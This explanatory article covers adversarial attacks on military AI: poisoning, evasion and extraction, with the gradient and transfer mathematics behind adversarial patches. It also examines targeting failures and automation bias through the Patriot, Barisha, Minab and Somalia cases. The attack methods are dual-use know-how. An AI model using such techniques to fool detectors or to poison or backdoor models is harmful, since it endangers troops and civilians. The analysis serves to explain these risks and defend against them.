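# How adversaries can make military and national-security AI fail, and what harm could follow

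## What does it mean for an enemy to make a military AI system fail?

An adversarial failure is an error that an opponent deliberately causes in an artificial intelligence (AI) system by manipulating its model, data or inputs. The model turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "tank". Many models come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules for doing this from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The study of attacks on such systems is called adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024.

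Armed forces use machine learning in four broad areas. The first is target recognition. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing on a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA that attacks American military AI to find its weaknesses, shows gun turrets that aim automatically and a drone that identifies a target on live video and then strikes it autonomously. The second is uncrewed vehicles, which use learned models to read terrain or to continue a mission after jamming cuts the link to the operator. The third is cyber defence, where models classify files and network traffic as harmless or malicious. Soldiers have begun to train with such tools, as *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) reports of one US Army unit. The fourth and newest is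 administration and staff work. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool meant to cut the time it takes to draft battle plans from days or hours to seconds.

### How a model learns, and how it errs

*The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (Gaston, 2021) contrasts traditional software, in which a programmer gives explicit instructions, with machine learning, in which behaviour comes from data or experience and the result is opaque and hard to predict. Nobody can write down in code which arrangements of pixels make up an aircraft. A learning algorithm therefore approximates the mapping from pixels to "aircraft" by analysing many inputs paired with their correct outputs (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*).

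The model contains many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the algorithm feeds the model a labelled example, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of examples. After training, developers usually freeze the weights and deploy the model on new, unlabelled data.

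A classifier assigns a whole input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an image "tank" or a file "malicious." Object detection is harder because it also requires finding the objects. A detector draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around parts of an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score.

The software reports a target only if its score reaches a confidence threshold, which people choose. Suppose a detector on a reconnaissance drone gives a shape under some trees a score of 0.62 for "tank". The software reports a tank if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. A low threshold produces more false positives (reports of targets that are not there), and a high one produces more false negatives (missed targets). Engineers also measure precision, the share of positive reports that are correct. If a system reports 50 tanks and 40 of them are real,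 its precision is 80 percent. An enemy can benefit from either kind of error. A false negative leaves a tank undetected, and a false positive can draw fire onto a decoy or onto civilians. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, gives a hypothetical example in which software analyzing satellite images mistakes students in a schoolyard for moving tanks.

According to *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this method assumes that the data a model processes in use resemble its training data and that the training labels are correct. Both assumptions are reasonable in a factory, but in national security an adversary has good reason to violate them.

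### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

A 2023 teaching script from the Software Engineering Institute, a US-government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts attacks by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency, defined the task of AI security with the same three verbs when he announced a centre for it that year, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

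An enemy can poison a model, making it learn the wrong thing, by corrupting its training data or a ready-made model that its developers build on. Shaza Arif writes in The Forge (2025), an Australian Department of Defence site, that poisoning could make a sonar classifier worse at telling friendly ships from hostile ones, but cites no case of this happening.

Kegelmeyer's own experiment, on 500 product-inspection records labelled "pass" or "fail", shows how poisoning can escape notice. Kegelmeyer first flipped labels at random. Accuracy on new data held up until nearly 200 of the 500 labels were false, but the developer's routine check, which tests the model on held-back portions of the training data, got steadily worse and so revealed the tampering. Kegelmeyer then grouped similar records into clusters and flipped whole clusters at a time. With 100 false labels, accuracy on new data fell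 to about 60 percent, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing on this balanced set, while the routine check still indicated about 90 percent. The likely reason is that the held-back records had the same false labels as similar records used for training, so a model that had learned those labels passed the test. A defender relying on this check would deploy a broken model in the belief that it was accurate.

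In an evasion attack, an adversary makes a deployed model fail by changing what it senses, without altering its weights. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) computed patterns that hid aircraft from detectors working on aerial images. A patch that was small relative to the aircraft could hide all of it, and one pattern worked on different types of plane. Patches of random noise of similar size had a much smaller effect, so the computed patches did more than cover part of the aircraft. But the team only added the patches to images digitally, and left testing printed patches on real aircraft to future work.

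A model reveals the wrong thing when an adversary uses it to recover facts about the model or its training data that its makers meant to keep private, for example by querying it until the answers are enough to build a copy. Brian Sadler, a scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Freedberg of *Breaking Defense* that an enemy who has the training data can work out the model's likely blind spots and design deceptions to fit them. Even a leak that does no direct harm can therefore help an enemy evade the model later.

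Other schemes group the attacks slightly differently. Kegelmeyer (2023) uses "subvert", "evade" and "reveal" for nearly the same groups. NIST starts from three kinds of violation familiar in computer security, which are integrity, privacy and availability. Availability covers attacks that the three verbs handle awkwardly, such as those that aim only to slow a model down or increase its energy use. For example, a turret's software might identify an incoming drone correctly but ten seconds late, without having learned anything false or revealed anything.

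### Enemy action, ordinary error and misalignment

A detector that misses a tank shows the same empty screen whatever the cause. The failure is adversarial only if an enemy caused it deliberately, for example by covering the tank in a pattern computed to fool the detector. A detector trained on images of clear weather might also miss the tank in fog. DARPA's *SABER* programme page calls this a natural degradation, which occurs when conditions in the field drift away from the training data, and notes that much of the work on robust AI has concentrated on it. NIST makes the same distinction and leaves plain inaccuracy outside the study of attacks.

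A misaligned model pursues an aim that its operators did not intend, with no enemy involved. An uncrewed ground vehicle would be misaligned if its developers had rewarded it only for average speed and it therefore took short cuts across ground its operators wanted it to avoid. Gaston, drawing on a classification of 74 AI incidents, calls this a failure of specification, meaning that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. The same classification also includes failures of robustness, in which a system operates unsafely because of its environment or its inputs. This category covers both the fog and the painted tank, so a purely technical description of an error does not establish whether an enemy caused it.

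The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Engineers can prepare a detector for fog by adding foggy images to the training set, but an enemy may look for the detector's weakest point and change methods when engineers retrain it. An error rate measured on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to the error rate under attack. Misalignment requires a better statement of the aim and closer supervision of the system's behaviour. Loose vocabulary hides these differences. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observe that people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, which they say leads to conceptual confusion.

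A failure is adversarial if an enemy meant to cause it. This includes failures caused by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an enemy has planted in a model during training, even though the model's operators never intended that behaviour. Mathematical methods make some attacks more efficient, but an attack does not have to be sophisticated. NIST recounts the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, got fake driving licences past a face-recognition service by wearing various wigs.

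### The mathematics of evasion

Write x for the input (the pixel values of an image, say), y for the correct label, f for the model and L for the loss. In training, the algorithm varies the weights to make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and varies the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d whose size is at most e.

Here d is the change to the input, and e is the budget, a cap that keeps the change small enough to go unnoticed or to be feasible. "Size" can mean the largest change to any single value in the input, the overall length of d as a vector, or the number of values changed. NIST calls an attack untargeted if the adversary will accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants a specific wrong answer, such as having a lorry classified as a missile launcher.

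A linear classifier, a simple kind of model, shows why small changes to an input can fool a model. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products, and reports "tank" if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 0.5, so it reports a tank. The enemy then lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.06. Each change reduces the total by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, so all 100 reduce it by 0.6, to −0.1, and the classifier no longer reports a tank. If the inputs are brightness values between 0 and 1, each has changed by only 6 percent of its range.

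Random shifts of the same size would almost never do this, because they mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is 0.006 × √100 = 0.06, about an eighth of what the enemy needs. The harm comes from coordinating the shifts, which fits how little effect the random-noise patches had in the aircraft experiment. Coordinated shifts can also do more when there are more inputs, and an ordinary photograph has millions. The largest possible change in a linear score is e times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum can grow with every added input even though each input still changes by the same small amount.

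Modern neural networks are approximately linear over a small enough region, though not overall. Within such a region, an attacker can use the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each input changes, in the same way as the weights in the example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the gradient to compute a noise pattern in a single step. In the demonstration that the Software Engineering Institute uses for teaching, adding the pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the model's answer to "gibbon", although the animal looked unchanged to people. Later methods take many small steps and bring the result back within the budget after each one.

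The formula overstates the attacker's control because it assumes that someone can set the pixels. An enemy on the ground can change the surface of a vehicle but not the pixels in a drone's camera, and a pattern put there has to work across different distances, angles, lighting and lenses. Attackers usually choose a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. Detectors are harder still to fool because, as NIST points out, the attacker must defeat the model in many bounding boxes of different scales, whereas a classifier gives only one answer to overturn.

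### What the attacker knows

In the linear example, the enemy had to know the sign of every weight to compute the harmful direction. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Researchers study this case mainly to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model's inner workings and at most can submit inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. If they include only labels, the attacker can still use methods that search along the boundary between one answer and another, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the model's general design but not its weights.

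NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any normal user. That reasoning fits a commercial cloud service much better than a target recogniser inside a drone, whose owner does not let the enemy query it repeatedly. But military models may not stay secret. Kegelmeyer warns that an adversary may deduce even a privately held model through reverse engineering or a network break-in. The enemy may also recover a model from a drone that comes down behind its lines.

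An enemy who cannot query the target model and has no captured copy of it can still try to exploit transfer, which is when an attack computed on one model also works on another. The enemy trains a substitute model for the same task, computes a white-box attack on it, and uses the result on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between classes.

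In the linear example, an attack built on a substitute can transfer to the target if enough of their weights match in sign. Suppose they match on 95 of the 100 inputs. Then 95 shifts push the score down and 5 push it up, for a net fall of 90 × 0.006 = 0.54, and the label still flips. With 80 matches, the net fall is only 60 × 0.006 = 0.36, and the attack fails unless the enemy raises the shift from 0.06 to about 0.09, which makes the change more conspicuous. The less closely the substitute matches the target, the larger the shifts the attacker needs. Real networks don't follow such simple arithmetic, but NIST cites work that found transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is.

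Most published successes come from the end of this range that favors the attacker. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) cautions that researchers have mostly run their demonstrations in the laboratory, with complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to real operations.

### Eight places to attack

The model is only one part of a fielded AI system. A diagram in Bastian's briefing shows data moving from the battlefield through sensors, storage and training to the deployed model, and marks eight places where an enemy could interfere.

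1. The environment during data collection. An enemy who knows where reconnaissance aircraft gather images could park decoys there, so that false examples enter the training set.
2. The sensors. The enemy manipulates the instrument directly, for example by shining a light into a camera.
3. The feed from sensor to data store. The sensor works properly, but the enemy corrupts its readings on the way.
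4. The database. An intruder alters stored images or their labels, as in the inspection-record experiment.
5. The model itself. The enemy tampers with it directly, perhaps during training, or in the "model market" that the diagram places among the stages of development.
6. The inference feed. This is the live data on which the deployed model works, and the enemy degrades it.
7. The model's answers. The enemy probes the system to extract information about the model or to recreate its training data.
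8. The scene in front of the deployed model. The enemy adds an adversarial patch, or the trigger for a backdoor planted earlier.

An enemy can make a system learn the wrong thing by staging scenes, altering databases or tampering with models. It can make a system do the wrong thing by degrading the data fed to a model in use or by using an adversarial patch, and it can probe a system to make it reveal information it shouldn't. Interference with a sensor or its feed belongs to the first group if the readings go into a training set, and to the second if they go to a model already in use.

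Several of these attacks use the same tools as ordinary hacking and electronic warfare, but Bastian distinguishes them from conventional attacks by their effect. Jamming that only cuts a drone's radio link is conventional electronic warfare, but it is an attack on AI if it distorts the data reaching the drone's model and causes the model to steer the drone the wrong way.

Attacks on the eight places also require very different kinds of access. To paint a vehicle or stage a scene, an enemy only needs to be present where the sensors are pointed. Altering a database or a model requires a network intrusion, an insider or a compromised supplier, and may happen years before the fighting. One attack can also help an enemy carry out another. An enemy can probe a model to build a substitute, use the substitute to design a patch, and put the patch on a vehicle. A backdoor attack must succeed twice,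 once in training and once in the field, and NIST notes that it is the only class of attack in the literature with that requirement. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks separately. In March 2025 Bastian told prospective contractors that most academic work had ignored both physically realisable attacks and the full pipeline, and that nobody had yet combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with adversarial AI in a single operation.

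## How does a wrong classification lead to deaths?

A wrong classification causes harm only when people and machines act on it. There are several steps between the sensor and the weapon, and someone could notice the mistake at each one. These steps are much the same whether the error came from an enemy, fog or an old record, so past accidents are the best evidence of how much damage a deliberately caused error could do. Nobody has shown that an adversary manipulated AI in any of the accidents described here.

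### From sensor to strike

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan strikes. The software company Palantir built the system under a contract that Air Force Times values at $1.3 billion. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision models on drone footage and other imagery.

The path from a wrong classification to deaths begins with sensing. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a talk in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield during the 2026 war. Combining reports from several kinds of sensor is known as sensor fusion, and it can expose an error that affects only one of them. For example, a canvas decoy may look like a tank to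 a camera but give off no engine heat. Comparing reports from the same kind of sensor helps little, because whatever fooled one camera will probably fool another.

Next, a model or an analyst labels the object. A second person who looks at the same image can catch a mistake about shape, such as a lorry labelled as a missile launcher. Mistakes about what a building is used for are harder to catch this way, because a school and a barracks can look alike from above.

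If the object is a building, staff then record it in a target database with its coordinates and supposed function. After that, most people work from the record, not the image. The US military's main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. An error in a record can survive for years unless someone notices how old the entry is, takes a new picture, or compares the entry with other databases and with the no-strike list, the Pentagon's list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is optional.

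When a campaign begins, the software ranks the recorded targets, suggests which unit should strike each one, and proposes a route and a munition. Military lawyers examine the list, and specialists in civilian harm may assess individual sites. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. A commander then decides whether to strike.

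The type of weapon determines whether anyone can check the target just before the strike. A drone operator watching live video may see children and hold fire, but a cruise missile aimed at a building's coordinates will hit it regardless of who or what is now inside.

This long sequence applies to what the US military calls deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. With a moving vehicle or an incoming missile, the same people may have only minutes or seconds, which leaves no time for most of the checks.

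### False positives and false negatives

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery of the American air-defence system Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software compared each object's flight path with criteria that engineers had written, rather than criteria learned from examples. The Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that these criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

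The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio query with a friendly code, was also probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider radar picture that other units had. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

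Twelve years before the Tornado false positive, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia produced a false negative. It never fired at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a rounding error in how the software counted time. After the system had run continuously for about 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second, enough to shift the radar's search more than half a kilometre from the Scud's true position. The radar found nothing there, and the software dropped the track.

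Human reviewers can reject a false alarm, as the crew in 2003 could have done by refusing to fire, but the crew at Dhahran had no alert to review. People can catch a threat that the software never reports only if they also watch the raw data. Adding reviewers therefore protects civilians and friendly aircraft more than it protects soldiers who are waiting for a warning.

A false positive usually endangers people at the supposed target's location, while a false negative usually endangers the force that relies on the system and the people it is defending. Commanders who fear an attack will tend to lower the confidence threshold to miss fewer threats, which shifts some of the risk onto bystanders.

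### Why most reports can be false

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 objects, such as vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are military targets. It reports 95 percent of the targets and wrongly reports 1 percent of the other objects. These numbers are invented, but most people would call such a detector good.

The detector finds 95 of the 100 targets. It also reports 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects, which comes to 999. Of its 1,094 reports, 95 are correct, so its precision is 95 / 1,094, or 8.7 percent. More than nine reports in ten are false, because the harmless objects outnumber the targets by almost a thousand to one. In general:

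precision = (targets × detection rate) / (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-positive rate).

An enemy can worsen the result from either direction, with decoys that attract false reports or with camouflage that hides real targets.

| Situation | True reports | False reports | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 95 | 999 | 5 | 8.7% |
| Decoys double the false-positive rate | 95 | 1,998 | 5 | 4.5% |
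| Camouflage halves the detection rate | 47.5 on average | 999 | 52.5 on average | 4.5% |

Decoys and camouflage reduce precision by the same amount here, but camouflage also leaves more than half of the enemy's force unreported. With decoys, the detector still finds as many real targets as before, but someone has to sort the 95 true reports from twice as many false ones.

For half of its reports to be correct, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate in the example. Searching a smaller area with a higher share of targets also helps. If the same detector scanned 1,000 objects on a known battlefield and 100 of them were targets, it would make 95 true reports and 9 false ones, a precision of 91 percent. A detector that performs well over a front line may be close to useless over a city, even with images of the same quality.

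### How accurate is Maven?

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and old. In 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to US military personnel. In bad conditions such as snow, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Manson's later book *Project Maven* reports that in new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first generation of models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) repeats these figures from an article in The Intercept.

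Neither set of figures describes the models that American forces used in Iran in 2026, which may be much better. The 2024 figures also give only the share of tanks that Maven recognised, not how often it reported a tank where there was none, so nobody can judge the danger to civilians from them alone. In the example above, a detector with a 60 percent detection rate would have a precision of 5.7 percent if its false-positive rate were 1 percent, but 86 percent if its false-positive rate were 0.01 percent.

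Weather caused the gap between 60 and 30 percent without any enemy effort, but an opponent who knows that the system performs badly in snow can choose to move in snow.

### How much time does a reviewer have?

On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, according to The Decoder. One team working for 24 hours without a break could spend about 86 seconds on each target, and ten teams working in parallel could spend about 14 minutes on each.

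A reviewer with 86 seconds can open a record, glance at an image and confirm that the coordinates match, but does not have time to order a new satellite picture, search the internet for the building's name or telephone the analyst who made the entry. Fourteen minutes would allow a web search but probably not a new picture.

This calculation is rough. The military has not disclosed how many teams it used, and planners had studied many of the fixed sites in Iran long before the war, so they had earlier chances to find mistakes. But that earlier study helps only if it was correct and recent. If the final reviewers assume that someone else has already checked the intelligence, they save time by skimping on the one check that could still catch a new error.

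False reports also take up this time. If one team had to review all 1,094 reports from the invented detector in a day, it would have 79 seconds for each. If decoys doubled the false-positive rate, it would have only 41 seconds, so an enemy could make the review worse without deceiving any reviewer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to search less for evidence against it. It leads them to overlook events when the aid gives no alert, and to follow the aid's wrong advice even when better information is available.

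In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced important events and was usually right, while others had only the gauges, which were always accurate. Students with the aid responded to about 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it responded to 97 percent of such events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many students obeyed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

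*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes a more recent experiment with a task closer to targeting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them suggestions from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave soldiers more likely to trust AI too much than no course would, though the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

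Training can also make crews more likely to accept a wrong classification. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot crews' training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

Even when humans approve every target, the number of false ones on the list depends heavily on how much the reviewers trust the software. Suppose that reviewers examine the invented detector's 1,094 reports, reject 95 percent of the false ones and wrongly reject 5 percent of the true ones. About 90 real targets and 50 false ones remain, so even very good reviewers leave a list on which more than a third of the entries are wrong. If they instead trust the software, keep every true report and reject only half of the false ones, the list contains 95 real targets and about 500 false ones.

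Witnesses also warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti of the risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

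### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven's computer vision detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

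The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

On this account, the software correctly reported a vehicle. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, a person under pressure wrongly judged that a vehicle near the raid was a threat to it. A test of the model's accuracy would have counted the detection as correct. Without the software, the observers would have overlooked the car, and the men might have lived. More detections mean more decisions about what the detected objects are doing, and a commander has little time for those decisions during a raid.

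### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The teachers had already heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were telephoning parents to collect their children early. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the attack on the school the deadliest reported strike of the war.

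Counts of the dead differ. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people and injured between 95 and 111. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave an early figure of at least 175. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, and attributes it to Iranian state media, but the Associated Press reports 168 as state media's total for all the dead. Because the victims were identified by name, 157 is a firm minimum. The higher totals are harder to check because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable.

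#### How the school became a target

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance, according to The New Arab. The label in the American target database had therefore once been correct, or nearly so, but was out of date.

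At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

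Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The sources believed that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

Several other checks were weak or missing. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's office for civilian protection, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was known to be out of date and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped work on it. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. It is unclear whether anyone began the optional target vetting. A web search could have revealed the mistake, since the school had its own website.

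#### Human error or too much trust in Maven?

The earliest explanation for the strike was human error. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have caused it and that human error was more probable. Albergotti reached the same conclusion in March after interviewing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. On this view, analysts had put the compound on a target list long before the war and missed the signs that part of it had become a school. Albergotti adds that software that can compare satellite images or search public listings might have caught the error.

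In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises that account, military records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not find that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

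The two accounts are compatible. An outdated human judgement explains why the label was wrong, and excessive trust helps to explain why nobody corrected it. If Maven relied on the old database entry, its recommendation repeated that mistake and added no new evidence about the building, though it could have looked to staff like a second opinion.

Whether Maven changed the outcome remains uncertain. Planners working by hand from the same database might also have chosen the compound. But a slower process would have produced fewer targets on the first day and left more time for each, and someone might then have heeded the alerts. Both accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, though Bloomberg's had the advantage of being close to the internal review and speaking later, when more facts were known.

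When Airwars and The Intercept asked about Maven's record, a Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The published reply does not address the claim that staff trusted the recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but automation bias could still have led that person to trust the recommendations too much.

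The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this. By July, the inquiry had sat with a military command for months, and leaders had held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, three sources told CNN (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, 2026). President Donald Trump said around the same time, "I don't think it was us." In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

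Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automatic comparison of target records with public maps could well have flagged the school. Such a check would help most if it used sources not already in the target database, and if staff could not dismiss its warnings as easily as they dismissed the alerts before the strike.

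The Minab case shows a weakness that an enemy could exploit, although no public evidence indicates that an enemy deceived anyone there. An enemy who planted a false entry in a target database, or kept an outdated one in place, would not need to fool an image model.

### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous overall. Shabibi tried to answer this question with Airwars' records from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

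Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 recorded deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 (14%) to about 31 of 153 (20%). With so few strikes, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time, even if the underlying risk had not changed. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is therefore weak.

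The evidence about the cause is weaker still, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Looser rules alone would lead to more strikes and more harm per strike, which is the pattern Airwars recorded.

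The figures also do not rule out that Maven played a part in the deaths. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the rise in strikes. Deaths per strike would not reflect that effect. Its early models were also inaccurate in unfamiliar terrain, but this may matter less in Somalia because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

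Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven caused the additional deaths. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes made under the same rules without it, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

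## Can an enemy hide from, or mislead, AI that looks for targets?

Researchers can hide vehicles almost completely from recognition software by editing the images directly. Patterns printed on real vehicles have worked much less well, and the few full-size tests give different estimates of the gap. Simulated attacks on radar recognition have become stronger since 2022, but nobody has shown one working against a real radar. Most of these experiments tested whether an enemy could hide a target, not whether it could make the software report a target that is not there, although a false report is more dangerous to civilians.

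### Why a printed patch is hard to make

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make an image model err. The pattern a camera records differs from the one the attacker designed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and sun, shade and glare alter the printed colours further. The pattern also appears squashed from an angle and smaller from a distance.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) quantify two of these problems in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46 percent less vivid than the ones they had specified. They also calculated how much detail a camera would capture from above, using a 2-metre patch made up of 256 small squares on each side and a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each pixel blends about seven squares in each direction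 into one colour, so finer detail is lost, even if it worked on the computer. The whole patch fills only about 36 by 36 pixels, or 18 by 18 if the same camera is twice as high.

The usual remedy, averaging over many simulated views, is called expectation over transformation. Designers look for the pattern p that does best on average:

maximise the average of L(f(A(p, x, t)), y) over many scenes x and conditions t.

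Here f is the model, y the correct label and L the loss, as before. A pastes the patch into scene x under conditions t, such as a certain distance, angle and brightness. The computer draws new conditions at random for every step, so a pattern that works only from one angle scores badly. In principle, the resulting patch should also work under real conditions that resemble the simulated ones.

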